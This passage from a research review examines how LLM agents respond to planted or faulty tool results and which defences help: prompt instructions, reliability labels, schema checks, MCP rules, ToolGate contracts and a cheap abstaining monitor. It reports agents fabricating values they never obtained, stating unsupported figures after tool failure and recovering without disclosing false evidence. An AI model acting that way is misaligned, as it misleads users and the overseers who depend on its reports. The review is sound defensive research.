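Hedging probably didn't cause the failures. A misleading result could cause both the hedging and the failures. So could a hard question, since an agent in this kind of loop writes its first thought before it has seen any result and can hedge there. Still, the finding suggests that doubtful language isn't a reliable sign that the agent will correct itself, because it can write that it is uncertain and then search for the same wrong thing again.

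Zhang and colleagues combined hedging with other features of the first step, such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. A simple statistical model using only these features could predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, the AUROC for Qwen dropped to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the later results mattered more than the first step.

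*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this kind of recovery on a larger scale. It took runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs judged. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was false but fluently written.

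The high recovery rate is consistent with the much higher adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' search task, where every further search repeated the falsehood. The recovery rate is also high partly because the questions were chosen from those the agent had already answered correctly once. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the conditions, compared with 71 to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

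When an agent recovers from a false result without mentioning it, the agent may have recognised the error, or later evidence may have outweighed the false result. The difference matters in a longer task because the false result stays in the conversation, and if nobody has marked it as false, the agent may use it again for the next request. A test that ends after one answer can't detect this reuse.

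Agents can also fail to use evidence that contradicts an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or automatic checks flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Most of the errors were bad decisions or invented facts, not wrong tool results. The sample also leaves out runs that an agent rescued by using such evidence, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

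### Which step a defence changes

Detecting an error, rejecting the result, recovering and telling the user are separate steps, and a defence may improve one without affecting the others. For example, an alarm that a result looks wrong would have given the agent new information in at most 50 of the 528 runs where the two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code executor, because the reasoning in the other runs already mentioned a conflict. With search, it would have done so in up to 639 of 1,401 such runs. An outside alarm may influence the agent more than its own doubts do, but in the code runs it would have to work mainly by getting the agent to reject a result it already suspected.

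In other settings, the main obstacle is that agents don't notice the wrong result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, in which the agent stated a specific result it had never obtained. These fabrications occurred when the agent accepted faulty data as soon as it received it, before retrying anything. An alarm at that point could give the agent information it lacked.

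A warning is useful even when the agent has no fallback. If the agent distrusts its only source for last night's football score, it can tell the user, who may be able to check elsewhere.

The adoption rate does not count such warnings. Muse Glimmer adopted plausible search errors about as often as the average model, but it warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted an error, which makes its mistakes easier to catch. A lower adoption rate also does not guarantee more correct answers, because an agent can reject the planted error and give a different wrong answer. A developer testing a defence therefore also needs to measure accuracy and count the warnings.

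## Does telling an agent to doubt its tools help?

Agents told to doubt or verify their tool results usually adopt fewer wrong ones, but the effect on recent models is small. In tests with six models and three kinds of tool, the better instructions lowered the adoption of wrong results by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points, from starting rates of 39 to 75%. One of these instructions also made agents less accurate when the tool was right. An older experiment found a gain of 35 points for one model, and a recent experiment found no gain.

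### The broken calculator

The 35-point gain comes from tests that Sun and colleagues ran in 2024 with a deliberately broken calculator. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each prompt contained a problem, the calculator's output and an instruction to refer to that output. The researchers altered the outputs by replacing a digit, inserting or removing digits, or reversing the sign, so that 25 might become 21, 205 or −25.

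One study compared a prompt that didn't mention errors with three kinds of warning. The simplest was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the output. Another added a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the disclaimer. The last was a checklist that covered the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and then all the digits.

This table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step with the broken calculator. The "no tool" column shows the percentage when they reasoned step by step without a calculator.

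| Model | No tool | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 52 | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 76 | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The confidence score and the checklist relied on more information than a developer would normally have. A calculator doesn't produce confidence scores, so the researchers calculated one from the number of characters separating the wrong answer from the right one. The checklist named the kinds of error they had introduced. Even so, neither was consistently better than the plain disclaimer.

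With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5 scored about as well as it did with no calculator. The disclaimer seems to have made the model do the sums itself, which helped because it could do most of them. GPT-4 gained only three points because the broken calculator had lowered its score by only three.

Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. Without any warning, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5 from 23% to 46%. When the prompt also included worked examples, the model reached 87% with no warning and 89% with the disclaimer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, more recent agents fabricated results 8.3 percentage points more often when they couldn't reason step by step.

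### Rejecting correct results

Every output in that table was wrong, so ignoring the calculator completely would not have hurt a model's accuracy. To measure how often models reject correct outputs, Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each one.

GPT-4 made the right decision at least 91% of the time with every prompt. With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 79% to 86% when it answered directly, but fell from 70% to 67% when it reasoned first. The smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly erred by accepting wrong outputs when they had no warning, but shifted towards rejecting everything, including many correct outputs, when they were given one.

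Step-by-step reasoning also caused false rejections. In most of the mistakes models made while reasoning, they miscopied a number from the arithmetic problem, got a different answer and rejected a correct output. A model's own check is useful only if it is more reliable than the tool.

The researchers also tried the warnings on errors they hadn't planted, from two parts of a household robot's software, one that chose the next movement and one that named the objects in view. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had to accept or reject each output, and the researchers scored these decisions using F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across eight comparisons, the disclaimer changed the score by between −2 and +6 points. A checklist of common planning failures, such as reaching for an object that is too far away, raised Gemini's score on movements from 49 to 63 when it answered directly, but changed the score by three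 points or less in the other seven comparisons. Both models also rejected many correct outputs from the object detector.

### Compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three short additions to the agent's standing instructions using six of their models, this time in a full agent loop.

With COMPARE, the agent had to identify the claim its answer depended on, compare the tool result with its own knowledge and the task's constraints, and base its answer on that comparison. With VERIFY, if a result conflicted with its knowledge or the task, it had to make one substantially different check for independent counterevidence, rather than repeat the same query or program. With DISCLOSE, it had to tell the user about any important inconsistency, including the competing claims, the basis for each and which one it had used.

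In this table, accuracy is the percentage of right answers when the tool was correct, and adoption is the rate at which the agent adopted the tool's plausible errors. A good instruction lowers adoption without lowering accuracy.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
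| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

The adoption rates for search somewhat overstate how much the instructions helped. The rates count only questions where the agent saw a planted answer, and the instructions changed which questions those were. With COMPARE, GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but it fell by only 3.1 points on the questions where the model saw the planted answer both with and without the instruction. Counting only such questions, the average reduction in search across the six models was 5.3 points for COMPARE, 4.0 for VERIFY and 2.9 for DISCLOSE.

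Almost all of the accuracy lost with COMPARE in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average of the other five models moved by about 0.1 points. In the corrupted runs, a planted answer reached Qwen on only 204 of the 418 questions with COMPARE, compared with 381 with VERIFY. The instruction to compare search results with its own knowledge probably led Qwen to answer many questions from memory without searching. Its answers from memory are right about 42% of the time.

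Accuracy losses were more widespread in the summarising task. COMPARE lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 75.7% to 64.2% and that of GPT-5.4 mini from 65.8% to 58.1%. On famous novels, it cut average adoption of the planted claim from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also cut accuracy from 60.0% to 49.5%. A model that knows *Moby-Dick* can write its own summary and leave out the planted claim, but it may also leave out the true claim the researchers were looking for.

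VERIFY did not measurably reduce accuracy with any of the tools, and it lowered adoption of wrong results under unfavourable conditions. Repeat searches still returned the planted answer, and a second request to the sub-agent produced the same report, so the improvement can't have come from better evidence. It may have come from the agent thinking harder about the conflict.

DISCLOSE is harder to judge by these numbers, because they leave out warnings to the user, which were its main purpose.

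### Differences between models

Individual models differed widely from the averages. In search, only GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer showed a statistically clear reduction with COMPARE or VERIFY. Gemma-4-31B changed by less than half a point with either. It had plenty of room to improve, since it adopted 66% of plausible search errors without them.

With the code executor, GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano benefited most from different instructions. COMPARE reduced mini's adoption of wrong results by 25.1 points, while VERIFY reduced it by 7.4. For nano, the reductions were 7.1 points with COMPARE and 29.1 with VERIFY. The wording of the instructions doesn't make the reason obvious. An instruction can also increase adoption of wrong results, as DISCLOSE did by 11.5 points for Muse Glimmer in the summarising task.

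An instruction that works on one model may therefore not work on another, so developers need to test it on their own model, with both correct and wrong tool results.

### When is a false rejection worth it?

How much an instruction helps overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let $p$ be the fraction of results that are wrong, $\Delta_a$ the reduction in adoption when they are wrong, and $\Delta_c$ the loss of accuracy when they are right. Suppose, generously, that every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer. The instruction then raises overall accuracy only if

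$$p\,\Delta_a>(1-p)\,\Delta_c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_a+\Delta_c}$$

For COMPARE in search, $\Delta_a$ is 5.3 and $\Delta_c$ is 3.3, so search results would have to be wrong at least 38% of the time for COMPARE to help overall. For the sub-agent, $\Delta_a$ is 9.8 and $\Delta_c$ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 31%. Few developers would keep a tool that was wrong so often. Excluding Qwen3-30B, however, lowers the threshold for search to about 2%, so this result also depends heavily on the model.

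The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If adopting a false result is ten times as bad as losing a correct one, the 38% threshold falls to about 6%. That weighting might apply to an agent that asks a person for help when it doubts a result, but it wouldn't apply to one that replaces a correct search result with a wrong answer from memory, since the user then gets a false answer either way.

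VERIFY did not measurably lower accuracy, so this kind of threshold doesn't limit its use. Its main drawback is the time and money spent on extra checks, which it requires only when the agent sees a conflict.

### Labels on search results

A tool provider could also label each result to show how far to trust it. Yang and colleagues added a source name or a reliability rating to the corrupted search results and told the agent to consider the label when choosing its answer.

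| Label on the corrupted results | Adoption |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4 |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2 |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0 |
| Source: X | 71.1 |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5 |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8 |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7 |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3 |
| Reliability: High | 74.9 |

Whether a result was attributed to a news agency or a discussion site barely affected the models' answers. Labeling its reliability "Low" or "High" had a slightly larger effect. On questions where a model was given the planted answer under both labels, it adopted that answer 4.4 points less often when the label was "Low". All six models showed this drop, but they still adopted 70.3% of the planted answers labeled "Low".

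The labels had no statistically clear effect without the instruction to consider them. The average adoption rate was then 73.8% for "Low" and 74.6% for "High". Developers therefore can't expect a "reliability" field to change an agent's behaviour unless they also tell the agent what to do with it.

The instruction itself may also have had an effect. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 81.4% without a label to 67.2% with "Low", but it also fell to 74.6% with "High", which should have encouraged it to trust the results.

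This was a hard test for labels because all the results in a search had the same label. The agent couldn't choose a source marked "High" over one marked "Low", which is how labels would be most useful. The experiment also covered only corrupted results. In practice, a provider would sometimes put "Low" on a correct result, and the agent might then reject it.

### Small gains and no gain

Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt that warned the agent its tools might be unreliable, using HotpotQA with 30, 50 or 70% corruption of tool outputs. Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.9, 2.9 and 5.7 F1 points at those levels, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2, 4.6 and 1.4. These gains are small compared with the 40 points Qwen lost when every search was misleading.

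Kraishan told agents to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they had expected, and found no improvement. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5, both with and without reasoning. The agents noticed 60.6% of silent errors when they didn't have the instruction and 59.6% when they did. The rate of false alarms didn't change either.

This result is not conclusive, because it rests on about 95 trials with silent errors in each condition. If those trials were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 14 points, wide enough to hide a gain as large as those from COMPARE and VERIFY. Kraishan also describes it as a test of one prompt on two models, not of prompting in general.

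The agents' standing instructions may also have weakened the effect. With or without the extra line, they included a direction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. This encourages the agent to carry on, which fits poorly with an instruction to check each result.

### Why do the results differ?

Kraishan suggests that the calculator experiment was easier because the models had to judge a single output on request. An agent in the middle of a task has to notice the error while keeping track of its plan.

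The calculator results offer some support for this. Without any warning, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted or rejected 79% of outputs when that was all it was asked to do. Half of those outputs were correct, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong ones. When it had to produce an answer using the same kind of wrong output, only 23% of its answers were right. Some of that gap is because answering a sum is harder than rejecting a bad answer, but GPT-3.5 could solve 61% of the sums on its own. It seems to have used many outputs that it would have rejected if asked to judge them.

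Still, an instruction can work in the middle of a task, since COMPARE and VERIFY both reduced adoption in an agent loop. But that loop was short, and in the code task the agent had only one calculation to think about. No experiment here tested the same warning on the same errors in both a short task and a long one, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The experiments also measured different things. Kraishan counted how often agents noticed an error, while Yang and colleagues counted how often agents used the wrong result. Many agents already doubted results they went on to use, at least with the code executor. An instruction could therefore make agents use fewer wrong results without improving detection, by specifying what to do when they doubt one. COMPARE and VERIFY both do this, while Kraishan's instruction is only to check.

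How obvious the errors were explains less. A reversed sign is easier to spot than the name of a former chancellor, and Sun and colleagues found that models rejected outputs more often when more of the characters had changed. But the misleading results in Zhang and colleagues' main test were often about an unrelated subject, and their sceptical prompt still helped only a little. Some errors in Kraishan's test were also obvious, such as the impossible fuel level.

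### What the agent can do instead

The size of the gain seems to depend more on what the agent could do after rejecting a result. Most models could do the calculator sums without the tool, but Zhang and colleagues asked about facts that a small model often doesn't know. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 F1 on HotpotQA when its searches returned no evidence, so it could answer very little from its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that an automatic check that repeated each query was limited in the same way.

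COMPARE and VERIFY show the same pattern within a single experiment. This table gives the adoption rates by question type, averaged over the six models.

| Item | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that never change | 72.6 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| Facts that change fast | 80.3 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Nineteenth-century novels | 33.0 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Papers newer than the models | 58.2 | 54.1 | 58.3 |
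| Addition | 21.6 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Logarithms | 66.6 | 53.0 | 58.7 |

COMPARE reduced adoption by 12.6 points for facts that never change but by only 4.3 points for facts that change fast. It worked well on novels and hardly at all on papers published after the models' training. VERIFY had no effect on those papers, because the agent had no knowledge of their contents and no other way to find out. Telling an agent to doubt its tools therefore helps least with questions about recent or fast-changing facts, where it most needs them.

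A working tool can make up for knowledge an agent lacks, which makes it harder to test whether an instruction to verify helps. An agent told to verify a result usually attempts the task again, and that attempt might have found the right answer without the instruction. Tao and Yin separated the two effects in their data-analysis tests. In one condition, the agent did the task twice and gave its second answer, with no access to the first. In another, it received its first answer as an untrusted claim and had to check it against the source data. A third condition added a general checklist of items such as units, filters and denominators. Each attempt had the same limits on steps and on the length of each model response.

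When only one tool result was wrong, a plain second attempt was competitive with the explicit checks because the tool was working normally by then. When the tool kept returning wrong results, agents continued to adopt them even after checking. A before-and-after comparison can therefore credit an instruction with an improvement that came from retrying with a working tool. Showing the agent its first answer can focus the check, but it may also anchor the agent to the mistake.

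### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a much larger effect from one specific sentence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as the balance of a bank account. The tool never returned a usable value. Sometimes it reported an error, but usually it returned a record marked "ok" whose value was missing, out of date, blacked out or garbled (e.g. "#Zx!!").

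With a typical set of instructions, which told the model to base its answer on the value from the tool, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition. In all but one of these, the model stated a value that the record didn't support, and in the other it declined to give a value but misstated the reason. None of them followed an explicit error. When the value was blacked out in a record marked "ok", the rate was 45.3%.

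Sethi and colleagues then added a sentence requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 out of 688, or 0.87%. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's value had helped much less, leaving 10.17% of responses dishonest. They conclude that the model needed a named alternative to answering. A general instruction to be careful doesn't provide one, because the model still has to decide what a careful response would be.

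This success may not carry over to plausible errors. A model can detect that "#Zx!!" is not a bank balance, but if the tool returned $4,182.30 for an account that held $400, the model would have no reason to write "FAILED". The test also contained only unusable results, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly. A developer who adopts the sentence should also test it on correct results to see how many it causes the agent to reject.

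A message can also address the specific error that has just occurred. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a monitor checked agents against the structured output of their tools and sent them corrective instructions during the task. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The wording was only part of this intervention, since the monitor also had to detect when something was wrong.

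### What agents are told by default

Developers often build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness with its own standing instructions. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions of nine frameworks, and none included guidance on handling tool errors or unusable results.

They then ran Gemini with the instructions from three of them. The dishonest share was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI. The procedure for the last two was simpler, so the comparison is rough, but CrewAI's instructions were also the strictest about requiring a final answer. An agent that must always produce one has little opportunity to report that its tool failed. The sentence about retrieval status also worked unchanged in three other frameworks, so a developer may be able to add it without rewriting the existing instructions.

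## What can a schema check catch?

A schema check can catch a tool result with missing fields, data of the wrong type or impossible values, but not a plausible but wrong value. The harness runs the check as ordinary code before the model reads the result, so it doesn't depend on the model doubting the result, as a warning in the prompt does. It takes almost no compute. How much it catches depends on the rules the developer has written, and each rule can also reject a correct result.

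### From parsing to a decision

The harness first parses the result, converting the text into structured data. Many tools return JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. If the output of such a tool isn't valid JSON, perhaps because the connection dropped partway through, parsing fails and the check ends there.

Next, the harness compares the data with the schema. Every required field must be present, and each value must have the right type, such as a number or text. A more detailed schema also limits the values, for example by requiring a price above zero or a status from a fixed list. Finally, the harness can test relations between fields, such as whether the prices add up to the total. Developers have to write these tests in code, because JSON Schema, the usual schema language, cannot add up fields or compare one with another.

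The harness can then pass the result to the model unchanged, pass it on with a note about the problem, block it, or call the tool again. Calling the tool again helps only if the fault was temporary. If the harness blocks the result, the agent has to rely on its fallback. If the harness adds a note, the agent decides what to do and may ignore the note.

*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes one such procedure, in which a language model simulates APIs and the harness has to check the responses it makes up. The harness parses each response and compares it with two schemas, one for successful results and one for error messages. If the response fits neither, the harness sends the simulating model a description of the error and has it try again. When a request only reads data, a second model also judges whether the content makes sense. Requests that change data skip this step, because the response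 is usually a simple acknowledgement and judging it would double the cost. A harness can't do quite the same with a real API, since sending a database a description of the error won't improve its response.

### Six faults in an order record

Suppose an agent for an online shop looks up an order for a lamp and a chair, and the tool returns this record:

```
{
  "status": "delivered",
  "item_prices": [20.00, 45.00],
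  "item_total": 65.00,
  "net_payment": 65.00
}
```

Suitable rules for this record resemble those that Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived from the order database of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve the customers of a simulated shop. The status must be a known one, prices must be positive, and the net payment must equal the item total unless the customer cancelled. This example also requires the prices to add up to the item total. With $p_i$ for the prices, $T$ for the item total and $N$ for the net payment, the rules for numbers are

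$$p_i>0,\qquad \sum_i p_i=T,\qquad \text{status}\neq\text{cancelled}\;\Rightarrow\;N=T$$

The table shows what happens to six faulty versions of the record. All six are valid JSON, so parsing alone would catch none of them.

| Fault | What the tool returns | Layer that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | No net payment | Required fields |
| Number sent as text | Item total "65.00", in quotation marks | Types |
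| Negative price | Lamp at −20.00 | Ranges |
| Unknown status | "delivrd" | Allowed values |
| Totals that disagree | Net payment of 56.00 | Relations between fields |
| Plausible wrong price | Chair at 54.00, item total and net payment both 74.00 | None |

In the last case, the shop's database has the wrong price for the chair, and the tool calculates both totals from it. The record is complete and consistent, so it passes every layer. If the error had affected only the chair's price, the prices would not have added up to 65.00, and the check would have failed without showing which number was wrong. A check that compares fields can catch a wrong value only if the error hasn't spread to the other figures in the record.

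The same rules can reject correct records. If the shop introduces the status "partly returned" and nobody updates the schema, the harness will reject every order with that status. A discount would break the rule about net payment. A number sent as text is still the right number, so a harness could convert it instead of blocking the record.

A schema check would catch some of the silent errors described earlier. A blacked-out bank balance, as in Sethi and colleagues' test, isn't a number, so a type check would stop it. But if an API ignores a filter, the inflated count it returns would pass because it is still a positive whole number. A truncated list of records would also pass, unless the response includes the total number of matches and a rule compares that total with the length of the list. Zhou and colleagues' catalogue likewise lists malformed API responses and semantic mismatches as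 separate exceptions.

### Checking the call instead of the result

Much of what researchers call schema validation checks the agent's call to a tool, not the tool's result. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), for example, checks that the function exists, that the arguments have the right names and types, and that no required argument is missing. This catches invented tools and arguments, but it can't detect a wrong result because the tool hasn't run yet.

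*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested schemas on models' own output, using agents that turn requests into structured orders. In a mode that constrains output to a schema, every order from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model named, was valid, but only 2.0% had the right content. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, also reached 100% validity, and 81.3% of its orders had the right content. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mode raised validity from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36.0% of its orders were right. These were the models' mistakes, not their tools', but they show that a valid format is weak evidence of correct content.

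### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol has stricter rules for tool calls than for their results. Every tool must declare an input schema, and the server, the program that provides the tool, must validate all inputs. An output schema is optional, but if a server declares one, its structured results must conform to it. The client, the part of the harness that connects to the server, "should" validate those results, which in technical standards means that developers can depart from the recommendation for good reason. A harness that never checks a result can therefore still comply. The protocol also recommends validating results before passing them to the model, but its rules for tools don't specify what to do with a result that fails.

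These rules are part of the protocol version released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Most tools in one large sample had no output schema to check against. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers that ranked highly on GitHub. All the tools had an input schema, as the protocol requires, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema. For the rest, developers who want to check results have to write their own rules. The sample didn't include closed-source servers, which may differ.

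A declared schema can also be too loose to catch much. One example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather tool that must return temperature and humidity as numbers and the weather conditions as text. The schema sets no limits on the values, so it would accept a humidity of 650% or "HTTP Error 502" as the weather conditions. The server's developer could add a range for humidity and a list of permitted conditions, but the protocol doesn't require either.

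The client may also check one version of a result while the model reads another. The protocol recommends that servers return structured data a second time as text, for older clients. In another of its examples, the structured data is a list of users and the text is a sentence naming them. If the client validates the list but gives the model the sentence, the check will miss any error in the sentence. Older clients may also reject a correct result because it is a list, according to Model Context Protocol notes on the change that first allowed list results.

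### ToolGate's rules before and after a call

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, combined checks on the call with checks on the result. (Their system is unrelated to the study of image questions with the same name.) It borrows from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about whether programs are correct. Each tool $t$ has a contract, written

$$\{P\}\;t\;\{Q\}$$

The precondition $P$ must hold before the tool runs, and the postcondition $Q$ must hold for its result. ToolGate also keeps a store of trusted facts, $S$, which starts with what the user has said.

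When the agent asks for a tool, ToolGate finds several candidates and drops those whose preconditions don't hold. A weather tool, for instance, needs a location in the store. It then runs one of the remaining tools and tests the result $r$:

$$S_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\text{Update}(S,r) & \text{if } r \text{ is well formed and } Q(S,r) \text{ holds}\\ S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the result fails, ToolGate discards it and tries another candidate. If no candidate produces an acceptable result, it reports a failure.

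One of the paper's examples shows how such a rule can be too strict. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the result. A second tool returns the same temperature and conditions with a humidity of 65%, and ToolGate accepts it. The first result already answered the question, so this was a false rejection. It led to only one extra call, but without a second tool the user would have got no answer. The rule was also too lax about the temperature, which only had to be a number, so ToolGate would have accepted 27 degrees instead of 72.

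Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate partly on MCP-Universe, a set of agent tasks that use real Model Context Protocol servers. The table shows average success rates on three kinds of task: finding locations and routes, managing code repositories and analysing financial data. ReACT is a plain agent loop, and ToolChain* is the strongest rival method.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
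| ReACT | 36.0 | 25.6 |
| ToolChain* | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| ToolGate without contracts | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| Full ToolGate | 57.0 | 38.0 |

The checks on results contributed more than the checks on calls. Removing the postconditions lowered GPT-5.2's score by 10.8 points, while removing the preconditions lowered it by 4.5, and DeepSeek showed the same pattern. ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is less certain because there are few tasks. On repository management, GPT-5.2 completed 15 of 33 tasks with ToolGate (45.45%) and 13 with ToolChain* (39.39%).

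ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all attempted calls on MCP-Universe. It stopped 17.6% before the tool ran, often because the agent had made up a value such as a file identifier, and discarded the results of another 11.8%. More than half of the discarded results were empty (6.3% of all calls). An API can return an empty list with a success code after a badly worded search, and rejecting that list prompts the agent to try something else. But an empty list can also be correct, as when a customer has no unpaid invoices. The rejection rates don't show how often ToolGate discarded a correct result.

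The experiment also didn't include deliberately corrupted results. ToolGate's gains came from faults that arose during the tasks, and many of these were visible in the result's structure, such as an empty list. The gains are not evidence that postconditions would catch the wrong price for the chair.

### The right weather for the wrong city

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested errors that still fit a tool's schema. Agents handled requests using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After an agent wrote its first call, but before the harness ran it, Gurram replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, London became Manchester, or a date moved by 180 days. With the city changed, the tool returned simulated weather for Manchester. A schema check would pass both the call, because Manchester is a city, and the result,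 because it is a correctly formatted weather report.

Seven models performed each task with and without the swap, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. The swap raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent ran at least one call after the swap and none of those calls failed validation, the rate rose by 45 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%.

The overall rise is smaller because many agents never ran a working call, so the swap often had nothing to affect. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for instance, used no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the swap. The 44.7-point figure better reflects the damage once a wrong argument gets through. But Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the swap, so the figure describes only that group and isn't a clean estimate of the swap's causal effect.

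In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 39 pairs, the error was a refusal to answer, which is less harmful than giving the weather for the wrong city.

Current agents may do better, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier and the harness didn't show them which arguments each tool expected. A schema check would still miss the swap. A more promising check would compare the call with the user's request and flag the mismatch, since the user asked about London. Gurram tried this on recorded runs, and it separated the runs with a swap from the runs without one. But the way Gurram created the errors partly guaranteed that result, so the check still needs a proper test.

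The measured harm depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram calculated the correct answers from the simulated tools and compared the agents' answers and calls with them. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs using only brief descriptions of the tasks, and found that the swap raised errors by just 2.5 points. The panel marked most answers wrong with or without the swap, so it detected little of the harm. A developer who measures a defence with such a panel could miss most of its benefit for the same reason.

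### Why a cheap monitor mostly abstained

Gurram also tested an automatic monitor that added about seven microseconds to each run. It withheld the agent's answer after a second error, whether from a tool or from validating a call, and withheld any answer containing a number that didn't appear in any tool result.

The monitor seemed to work well with GPT-4o-mini. It abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But abstaining at random also removes wrong answers. If a share $w$ of answers is wrong and the monitor lets through a random share $c$, the expected share of wrong answers is

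$$w\,c = 0.558\times 0.665 = 0.371$$

Withholding answers at random would therefore have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%. Only about 4 points of the monitor's 23-point reduction came from its choice of which answers to withhold.

Most of the monitor's abstentions, 139 of 201, came from the rule about repeated errors. Since the agents didn't know the tools' argument names, they often guessed wrong and wrote, for example, "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". When Gurram replayed the monitor on runs where the agents could see the argument schemas, these mistakes largely disappeared and the rule fired in only 2.7% of runs. The rule about unsupported numbers caused the other 62 abstentions, and only 24% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. It treated list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

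These results relied on a crude score that matched words in the answer to words in a description of the task. The monitor did worse when Gurram scored answers against the correct ones, which was possible for 475 tasks. It abstained on 186 of these, including 100 that the agent had answered wrongly without the monitor. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The agent answered 144 tasks correctly without the monitor and 41 with it, although some of that difference may reflect variation between runs.

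The monitor's error rule couldn't detect the swapped arguments either, because the swapped calls ran normally. It fired in 3.2% of runs with a swap and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. The monitor also couldn't catch agents that invented a result without calling a tool, since it had no tool result to compare with the answer. Agents did this in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Gurram traces most of these cases to the harness, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same response and never ran the call. A harness can prevent this by rejecting a final answer until it has run the call.

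## Do automatic warnings about suspicious results help?

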